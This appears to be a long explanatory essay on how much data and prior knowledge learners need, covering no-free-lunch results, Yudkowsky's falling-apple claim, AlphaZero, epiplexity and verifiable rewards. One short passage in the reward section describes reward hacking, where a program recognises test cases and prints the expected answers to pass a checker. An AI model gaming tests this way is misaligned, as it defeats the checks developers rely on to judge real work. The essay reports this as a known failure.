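Experiments can test whether real data are simple in a way that ordinary learners can use. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) did this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using networks that weren't designed for the data. They took tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. Such networks are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated.

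The networks still predicted new rows well. Goldblum and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit on each network's error from how far they could compress the trained network, and this limit accounted for most of its performance. They conclude that the networks' success came from a general preference for simple solutions, since the assumptions about images were no use here.

They found the same preference for simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Training may not be the only source of this preference, because untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple repeating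 patterns far more often than chance would.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether people have to pick the right model for each amount of data. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better on small datasets, while ViT-B/16, a larger network, does better on ImageNet, which has over a million pictures. The researchers averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset without anyone choosing between the networks.

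This is good evidence that many real problems share enough structure for one type of learner, but weaker evidence that all of them do, because people seldom publish datasets in which nobody has found a pattern. The networks also shared only a preference, and each had to learn its own table from scratch. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can't carry out some simple algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

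The assumptions a learner needs may take very few bits to specify. Goldblum and colleagues cite an image model close to the state of the art whose code fits into 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at eight bits per character. That count excludes the large software library the code relies on.

### Failure without an average

All the replies so far reject the uniform average. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results that don't use an average. In his setting, a learner watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. It succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point.

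Any method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. After any finite beginning, only one continuation makes all the method's later predictions correct. We can list all finite beginnings one after another, so we can also list all the sequences on which the method succeeds, but no list can contain every endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only where the first method fails. And for every method there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and some more, so no method is best.

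Relaxing the standard doesn't help much. Suppose a learner can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become a vanishing share of its predictions. It then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form what topologists call a meagre set. Imagine two players who take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. The second player can always make the learner fail by adding wrongly predicted digits on each turn until they make up at least half the sequence. Belot gets similar results for learners that give probabilities. They hold even if both the learner and the sequence must be computable, using a stricter definition of "meagre".

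Belot's results show that no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. They are consistent with Solomonoff's work because his predictor, which learns every computable source, isn't itself computable. A real program can only approximate the predictor's output, and it has no way to compute how close the approximation is.

These results don't rule out a learner that succeeds in the actual world. Belot says that learning becomes manageable once the possibilities are narrow enough, as when someone estimates the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. A meagre set of sequences can also have probability one, and one of his proofs uses a classical theorem that every probability distribution over these sequences puts all its weight on some meagre set. For example, if nature produced only sequences that eventually repeat the same block of digits forever, a single fairly simple program could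 learn all of them, and its failures on other sequences wouldn't matter.

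## How much could be inferred from three frames of a falling apple

A learner whose assumptions suit the world can manage with very little data. In a well-known illustration from his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Such a machine is an ideal reasoner that reweighs all its hypotheses correctly after each observation. The claim is weaker than it sounds out of context, because Yudkowsky calls relativity "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", though "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He thinks the machine might guess it from the first frame if it also saw how a bent blade of grass holds itself up.

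In the story, stars begin to flicker, and people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 read the flickering as a message sent at one bit per second. After a month and a half they have a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and the next one comes ten years later. By the third picture, their physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein made very poor use of the information his senses gave him. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it, but complains that people who hear of a limit assume it is close to what they are used to.

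Three months earlier, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, he had stressed that "to form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it". If Maxwell's demon had true beliefs about molecules it had never observed, it could turn warm water into electricity and ice cubes, which the second law forbids. He also says that gaining information takes thermodynamic work, but the amount is negligible here. At Landauer's bound, 500 bits would take about $1.4 \times 10^{-18}$ joules, so evidence, rather than energy, is the input that could run short.

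### Counting evidence in bits

An observation gives $k$ bits of evidence for a hypothesis if it is $2^k$ times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 2^k.$$

A hypothesis with a prior probability of $2^{-n}$ therefore needs about $n$ bits of evidence to reach even odds, and about seven more to reach 99%. Yudkowsky's example in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* is a lottery with 131,115,985 combinations, or nearly $2^{27}$. Suppose a box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps a quarter of the time for any other, so that each beep provides two bits of evidence. If 14 independent boxes beep for a combination, the odds are about two to one that it will win, and with 17 the probability is about 99%.

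In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to discovery. Picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, even if the choice feels like a hunch. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable, because anyone with enough evidence to find the equations probably had more than enough to believe them. A commenter objects that most theorists are confident and wrong, so Einstein may just have been the lucky one. But even with a thousand theorists guessing at random, luck would make up for only about ten of the 27 bits.

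Bits of evidence differ from bits of storage. Mark Xu points out that telling a stranger his name gives the stranger about 24 bits of evidence for a hypothesis with prior odds of one in a million. A gigabyte of random noise, by contrast, gives no evidence about anything outside the noise.

### What the three frames contain

A webcam frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 50 million bits, so three frames take up about 150 million. Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits, according to a commenter in the discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. If every stored bit were a bit of evidence about those laws, three frames would contain about 300,000 times as much evidence as needed.

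Very few of the bits in the frames are about gravity. Suppose the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and each pixel covers one millimetre. Gravity moves the apple about 11 pixels further by the third frame than it would have gone had it kept its average speed between the first two. If the reasoner can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel in each frame, it can measure this shift to within about a quarter of a pixel. A reasoner that had thought any shift between 100 pixels up and 100 pixels down equally likely would gain about eight bits from the measurement.

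Those eight bits support any theory in which the apple accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, including Newton's and Einstein's. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by about $gh/c^2$ of the distance, or $10^{-16}$ metres, which is less than the width of a proton. The film is equally likely under either theory, so it provides essentially zero bits of evidence for one over the other, and a longer film of the same fall wouldn't help.

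This also makes it hard to say what "under direct consideration" means for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction assigns relativity some probability before the first frame, so the question is how probable it is after the third.

### Two apples and a breeze

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that the passage is wrong, or at least misleading. He takes it to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He admits that Yudkowsky might only have meant that the machine would think of the equations, but replies that a monkey at a typewriter could produce them too.

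If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, and some markings disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. He grants that the machine could guess from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, and that a third frame could suggest acceleration. After that the frames soon become repetitive, and the machine could predict almost all of the twenty-first from the first twenty.

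titotal then asks whether the machine could discover that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}.$$

Each apple accelerates towards the other at $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds it moves about a millionth of a pixel. With no other forces, the apples would take a little over a day to collide. (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too small and a collision time of five days, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational pull between the apples. To measure gravitational attraction, Henry Cavendish used a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure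 to keep out draughts. titotal says nobody could perform such an experiment by accident.

Without that measurement, other explanations fit the film at least as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine has to suppose that there is an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in the picture. To prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, it would need observations like the slow drift of Mercury's orbit or the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal reveals at the end that both of his example pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

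He also counts the fact that two apples of different masses fall side by side without approaching each other as evidence against Newton. But one of Einstein's main clues was that everything falls at the same rate. Newton has to assume that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, whereas in Einstein's theory this follows from the geometry of spacetime. If a reasoner had thought the two apples' rates might differ by up to a factor of two, three frames showing them to be equal within a few per cent would give it about four bits of evidence for a theory that requires equality. That is weak evidence, and a film of a single apple wouldn't provide it.

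### Which theory is simpler?

Since the fall itself can't separate Newton from Einstein, much of the argument in the replies is about the prior. One commenter suggests that relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind that already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. Its equations fit on one line:

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2} R\, g_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}.$$

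titotal answers that Newton's law needs far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would just use a constant acceleration. The commenter replies that this confuses a simple theory with one that is easy to compute, since Solomonoff's prior ignores running time.

titotal concedes that relativity may have been the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, which included Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. Three pictures of an apple don't include those. This also helps explain how Einstein managed. Yudkowsky says in *Einstein's Speed* that he had almost no experimental data when he invented general relativity, but he did have theories that summarized centuries of other people's experiments. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, argues that Einstein followed physical insights, and that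 the story of his being led by beautiful mathematics is a myth.

Another commenter estimates that relativity or quantum theory would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. The reply is that the machine also needs "bridge rules" to get from the laws to the pixels. It must work out that there is a camera on a planet that has apples. These facts take far more bits than the laws, and a reasoner that penalizes total length might accept more complicated laws in exchange for simpler bridge rules. Nobody in the discussion calculates the length of the bridge rules, but guesses go up to about a megabyte.

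The most promising defence of Yudkowsky starts from the apple's existence. In a purely Newtonian world there might be no stable atoms or chemistry, and so no apples. A reasoner that could work out which simple laws give rise to apples and cameras might favour quantum theory and relativity together. titotal offers his computer-generated apple as a counterexample, and his critic answers that the program that generates it is more complicated than the laws of physics.

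titotal is right that the fall gives no reason to believe relativity rather than Newton. Yudkowsky's more modest claim could still be true, but only if the prior, or clues from the rest of the picture, do nearly all the work. If relativity takes 20 bits more to describe than the simplest rival and the pictures don't distinguish them, relativity has about a millionth of the rival's weight. The commenter who argued that relativity might be simple says he isn't defending the three-frame claim at all.

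### The fewest examples that guarantee success

Learning theory has a standard lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs, which depends on how flexible the possible rules are. This flexibility is measured by the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that separate "yes" from "no" on a flat sheet, the VC dimension is 3, because a line can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but no four points allow all sixteen. In $n$ dimensions, where flat boundaries replace lines, it is $n+1$.

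Suppose a learner has to find a rule with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and may fail to do so with probability at most $\delta$. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two older results into a lower bound on the number of examples $m$:

$$m \ge \max\left\{ \frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\ \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right\},$$

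where $d$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8 and $\delta$ is at most 1/100. With flat boundaries in 1,000 dimensions, an error of 1% and a failure probability of 1%, the first term is 3,125 and the second about 456. The learner therefore needs at least 3,125 examples. Hanneke proved that some algorithm comes within a constant factor of the bound when the labels contain no mistakes. With noisy labels, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

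*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a bound of the same form by counting bits. In the example above, the source might produce one familiar point 96% of the time and otherwise one of 1,000 rare points, whose labels are coin tosses. To keep its error below 1%, the learner must get at least three-quarters of the rare labels right. With the allowed 1% chance of failure, this takes about 187 bits of information about those labels. An example shows a rare label only 4% of the time, so it gives at most 0.04 bits on average. The learner therefore needs at least $187/0.04$, or about 4,700, examples.

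The bound is a worst case because the learner has to succeed for every rule in the class and every source of examples, including sources designed to make it fail. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, point out that the worst source can change with the number of examples, whereas a real learner usually faces one fixed source. On the source above, the expected error starts at 2% and halves with about every 17,000 further examples. To keep the error from falling this quickly, someone would have to switch to a source with even rarer points. Bousquet and colleagues prove that for a fixed source the best guaranteed error falls exponentially, falls as $1/m$, or can fall arbitrarily slowly, depending on the class of rules.

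The bound can't settle the argument about the apple because it assumes independent random examples, and the frames of a film are closely related. It also assumes the learner must succeed in every possible world, but Yudkowsky's reasoner only has to do well in worlds with simple laws.

### Evidence and computation

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the first term of the bound in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989), and note that it applies even to algorithms with infinite computing power. Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, each extra day of forecast needs one more bit of precision in the initial measurements. AI Impacts argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no superintelligence could recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable, although it might find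 patterns people have missed.

Computation could limit what is inferred even if the frames contain enough evidence. Yudkowsky assumes infinite computing power when he describes the theoretical limit in *That Alien Message*. A real machine that tried all $2^{500}$ descriptions of 500 bits, and erased one bit for each, would release at least $10^{130}$ joules of heat. That is about sixty orders of magnitude more than the energy in all the ordinary matter of the observable universe. Reversible computation could avoid most of the heat, but not the time needed to try every description. A physically possible superintelligence would have to search far more selectively, as Einstein did.

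Extra data can sometimes replace computation. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues discuss rules that consist of a fixed number of alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and not D, or E and F". With three alternatives, the minimum number of examples grows in proportion to the number of yes-or-no features, but the best fast algorithm they knew of needed a number proportional to the cube of the number of features. For 100 features, that is about 10,000 times as many examples if the constants are similar. An exhaustive search could use fewer examples, but its running time would grow faster than any power of the number of features.

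titotal acknowledges that a real AGI would not be confined to a few frames. It could read a physics textbook, where one line of symbols gives general relativity to anyone who trusts the author. It could also choose its own experiments, as Cavendish did. For questions that nobody has answered yet, its speed would then depend partly on how quickly it could build equipment and collect results.

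## AlphaZero: skill gained without outside data

In a board game, a learner can run experiments without building any equipment, because the rules determine what each move leads to. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by having it play only against itself, without studying human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours.

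### Search as the teacher

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the result, $v$, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training repeats three steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
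2. The program picks a move at random using $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared difference measures how badly the network predicted the result. The logarithmic term measures how poorly its move probabilities match those of the search, and the last term penalizes large weights.

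Suppose the network gives a winning move a probability of only 5%. The search tries the move, finds that it leads to checkmate, and returns to it in 400 of the 800 continuations. The update then pushes the network's probability from 5% towards 50%. Next time, the network rates the move highly without any search, so the search can use its 800 continuations to look further ahead. Improving the network therefore improves the search, and the network can then learn from the better search results.

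DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play the games and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks. After training, AlphaZero played a 100-game match against a leading program in each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (hours) | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Opponent in the match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) |
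| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero's training was short but took a lot of computation. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. The match against Stockfish shows that AlphaZero's network had learned which positions were worth examining, since AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match doesn't show which program made better use of its hardware, because AlphaZero ran on four AI chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors.

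AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at $10^{47}$, so the network trained on fewer than one in $10^{37}$ of them. It had to learn patterns that also held in the rest, and can't have won by memorizing positions.

AlphaZero had almost no knowledge of the games beyond their rules, though Silver and colleagues say it had none. They also arranged the network's inputs in a grid to match the board, scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. These additions take very few bits to specify. The learning method was a larger addition, since DeepMind had first developed it for Go. The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network, trained from scratch.

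### Did AlphaZero learn anything?

The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method fit into a short program. If the program also includes a random seed, a short number that fixes every random choice, the training run is deterministic. Someone who knows the program and the seed has no uncertainty about the final weights, so the weights contain zero bits of Shannon information for that person. The weights' Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces them, is at most slightly more than the length of the training program and seed. By both measures, AlphaZero's 44 million training games added almost no information.

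*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this clearly leaves out the megabytes of information that AlphaZero's weights hold about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. The paper traces this to both measures assuming that the observer has unlimited computation.

An observer with unlimited computing power would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero. Such an observer could play perfect chess with a few lines of code that follow every possible game to its end and choose the best move. No computer that people could build would finish running this code. A real player needs a substitute for the missing computation, such as knowledge of which positions tend to lead to wins, and this knowledge takes far more bits to write down than the rules do.

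### Information for an observer with limited computation

To measure this kind of knowledge, Finzi and colleagues imagine describing a dataset $X$ in two parts. One part is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and the other is the extra bits needed to pick out the actual data given those probabilities. They allow only programs that run within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that makes the total description shortest:

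$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with that much computation can learn. The remaining bits, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, are the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. A string of a million 1s has little of either. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns probability 1/2 to each side of the coin.

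These quantities can increase when a computer processes data. For example, encryption software uses generators that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. If a 256-bit seed produces a million binary digits, their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can predict the digits noticeably better than chance, so their time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, on the standard but unproven assumption that secure generators exist.

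But the generator creates only apparent noise, with almost no epiplexity. The theoretical evidence that a short program can create structure is much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that datasets with ever higher epiplexity exist, but their proof gives no example and guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. They acknowledge that natural data appear to contain far more structure than this. The case that simple rules can produce a lot of learnable structure therefore depends on experiments.

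### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data instead. A network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data, and it falls as the network learns. Their simpler estimate adds up how far the loss at each step is above its final level:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right),$$

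where $Z_i$ is the data at step $i$, $P_i$ is the network at that step and $P_M$ is the final network. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from five bits per token to three over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is one million bits. With random data the loss never falls, and with a very simple pattern it falls almost at once, so both give a small area.

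This estimate is only a heuristic. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which typically takes two to ten times as long. It trains one network on samples from another and counts the differences between their predictions. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than the number of bits estimated for any one dataset.

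### One-byte rules that create noise or structure

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether simple rules can create structure. Their automaton is a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers gave language models a starting row and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They measured information on a test set of 100 million tokens.

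With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so there was little structure or noise to find. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the result looked like pure noise. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation, which is the sign of high epiplexity. All three rules have eight-bit descriptions and run for the same number of steps. The amount of learnable structure therefore depends on what the rule does, and program length and the computation spent running it are poor guides to that amount.

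In a variation on this experiment, with 64 steps of rule 54, two kinds of model differed in a way that resembles the difference between AlphaZero and a perfect chess program. Models that predicted the final row directly had to learn about patterns that travel along the row and collide, and with more computation they learned more of this structure. Above a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out 16 rows, one for every four steps, did better, and their epiplexity was abruptly lower. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably learned the simple rule and were just applying it repeatedly. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

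Finzi and colleagues also used records of human chess games to test whether learned structure carries over to other tasks. Some models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and others saw the final position first. Both versions contain the same Shannon information. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, but the models learned more structure. After further training on 50,000 examples, the models that saw the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead. Two tasks in one game are limited evidence, and they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

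### What a closed loop can't learn

None of this lets a program discover facts about the outside world by computation alone. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the data processing inequality to language models that train on their own writing. Let $X$ be the facts the model should learn, $Z_t$ the model after $t$ rounds, and $D_t$ the text it writes. If nothing else enters the loop, then $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$ and

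$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t).$$

Through self-play alone, AlphaZero discovered the 12 chess openings that people play most often, because good openings follow from the rules. No amount of self-play could have revealed what people call them, since the names don't follow from the rules. Similarly, if a language model can't predict whether a new drug is poisonous, training it on a thousand of its own essays about the drug won't help.

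The inequality implies only that knowledge about $X$ can't grow. In practice that knowledge often shrinks, because a finite sample leaves out rare cases and the next model learns from a narrower set. Li and colleagues saw a related failure in a model that judged whether responses met requirements it had to infer from the conversation. When they repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer of the same responses each round and eventually rejected nearly everything. They give no figures, and the inequality alone doesn't explain why the judge became stricter rather than more lenient.

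An outside signal $S$, such as a laboratory test, raises the limit:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t).$$

The last term is what the signal adds to what the model already knows. Li and colleagues also count fixed human guidelines, programs that test code, and proof checkers as outside signals. They warn that an evaluator that changes along with the model stops being an outside signal, as their judge did.

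They conclude that synthetic data can improve a model only if this last term is positive. This condition fits the drug example but is hard to apply to AlphaZero. AlphaZero had the complete rules from the start, and the rules determine the best move in every position. An ideal reasoner would therefore learn nothing about correct play from the result of a game, and the term would be zero for all 44 million games. AlphaZero improved anyway, because it couldn't work out the results in advance and so they were new to it. Proof checkers likewise let a model turn computation into skill, even where there are no outside facts to learn.

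### Bits per game and bits per attempt

Reinforcement learning, which AlphaZero used, trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The reward usually contains very little information. A win, draw or loss provides at most $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and only when all three are equally likely, so the results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games add up to at most 70 million bits, or about nine megabytes. If 90% of games are draws and the rest are evenly split, each result provides about 0.57 bits.

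Most of AlphaZero's training signal probably came from its search rather than from game results. A chess player has 20 legal first moves, so learning which one the search ranks highest provides up to 4.3 bits, nearly three times the maximum from a game's result. The search also provides a new target at every later move. Silver and colleagues report 40 milliseconds per move during training, which implies about 90 moves per game if each chip played one game at a time. A complete game could then supply hundreds of bits about how the search ranks moves. AlphaZero generated these bits by computing 800 continuations per move.

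Language models often get much less information from each attempt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model tries to solve a maths problem or write a program, and a checker passes or fails the answer. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. On average, the verdict provides as many bits as its entropy, which is at most one bit and falls quickly when the problem is too hard or too easy.

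| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, so even at a 50% pass rate the verdict provides only 0.0001 bits per token. The larger Pythia model needed about three bits to encode each token of its test text, and at that rate 10,000 tokens of text would contain 30,000 bits. But most of those bits are noise that no model can learn to predict. Finzi and colleagues estimate that epiplexity made up only a tiny fraction of the information in samples of text, chess games and images, and that over 99% of the information in the images was random. The useful advantage of text is therefore much smaller than 30,000 to one.

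A few bits can be enough for a model that starts with a good prior. If it can already use 1,000 strategies, ten bits are enough to pick out the best. Li and colleagues argue that coarse verdicts can even make training more efficient, because they treat all correct answers alike and don't teach the model to copy the wording of one. They also warn that a model may learn a simpler way to pass than the one its developers intended. A program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers gets the same one-bit verdict as a program that solves the problem.

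More detailed feedback raises the limit. A checker that runs 20 tests and reports each result can provide up to 20 bits, and an error message can provide more. The extra feedback helps only if the training method uses it. Combining the 20 results into a single pass or fail reduces the maximum to one bit again.

### New mathematics from computation

In mathematics, as in chess, the rules determine what follows from the starting position, and a program can check whether each step is allowed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. OpenAI says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT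 Pro, its premium service.

That figure understates the computation needed to find a new result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. If it spent three hours on every problem, the average is about 32 hours per family. Training the model took further computation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also lists two exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

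Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct. International Business Times mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. It also reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims and that the independent panel OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

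The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results, or about 156 if each family has one main result, had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Lean proof is strong evidence that the argument is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question and that the result is new.

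By Shannon's measure, valid proofs add zero bits to the axioms they start from. They are still valuable to mathematicians, who could not have done the computation needed to find them all. Unlike AlphaZero, language models also learn from human writing, so these results don't show how much mathematics a program could discover from the axioms alone. Computation may no longer be the slowest step, because experts usually take months or years to check a major result, and more than half of the main results still had no computer-checkable version.

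## How much data a child, a language model and a game player need

OpenAI's model could draw on human mathematics because language models learn from far more writing than any person could read. A child hears between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12, according to the organizers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. Most leading developers no longer disclose how much text they use, but Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 320,000 times the higher estimate for a child and over a million times the lower one.

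So trillions of words can't be the minimum for learning a language, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a shortage of data probably won't stop AI. It is harder to say how much worse the models are at learning, because models and children learn different things from different kinds of data, and children don't start from nothing.

### What the word count leaves out

Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects and includes a lot of computer code and technical writing. A person reading its 27 trillion words at 250 words a minute would need about 205,000 years without sleep. No learner can learn facts without evidence for them, so some of this text is needed for a breadth of knowledge that no 12-year-old has.

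A child also learns from sights, sounds and touch. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 13 hours a day receives about $2 \times 10^{15}$ bits from one eye by the age of 12. At about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 150,000, Qwen3's training text comes to about $6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so by this count the child receives more data than the model.

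But most of what the retina sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, like the later frames of the falling apple. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words. Vision may matter more for learning how objects move and break. In BabyLM's 2024 track for models trained on images and text, no entry beat the organizers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence against the value of vision, because captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's twelve years of visual experience.

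Children can also choose some of their data. A toddler drops a spoon again and again to see what happens, and a parent's answer often addresses what the child has just got wrong. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) mentions a similar approach in BabyLM, a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one.

### A prior of less than a gigabyte

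The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it can hold two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most $6.2 \times 10^9$ bits, or 775 megabytes. This is the upper limit on any prior that evolution passes to a child through DNA. The real amount must be well below it, since the genome also encodes organs other than the brain, and much of it has no known function.

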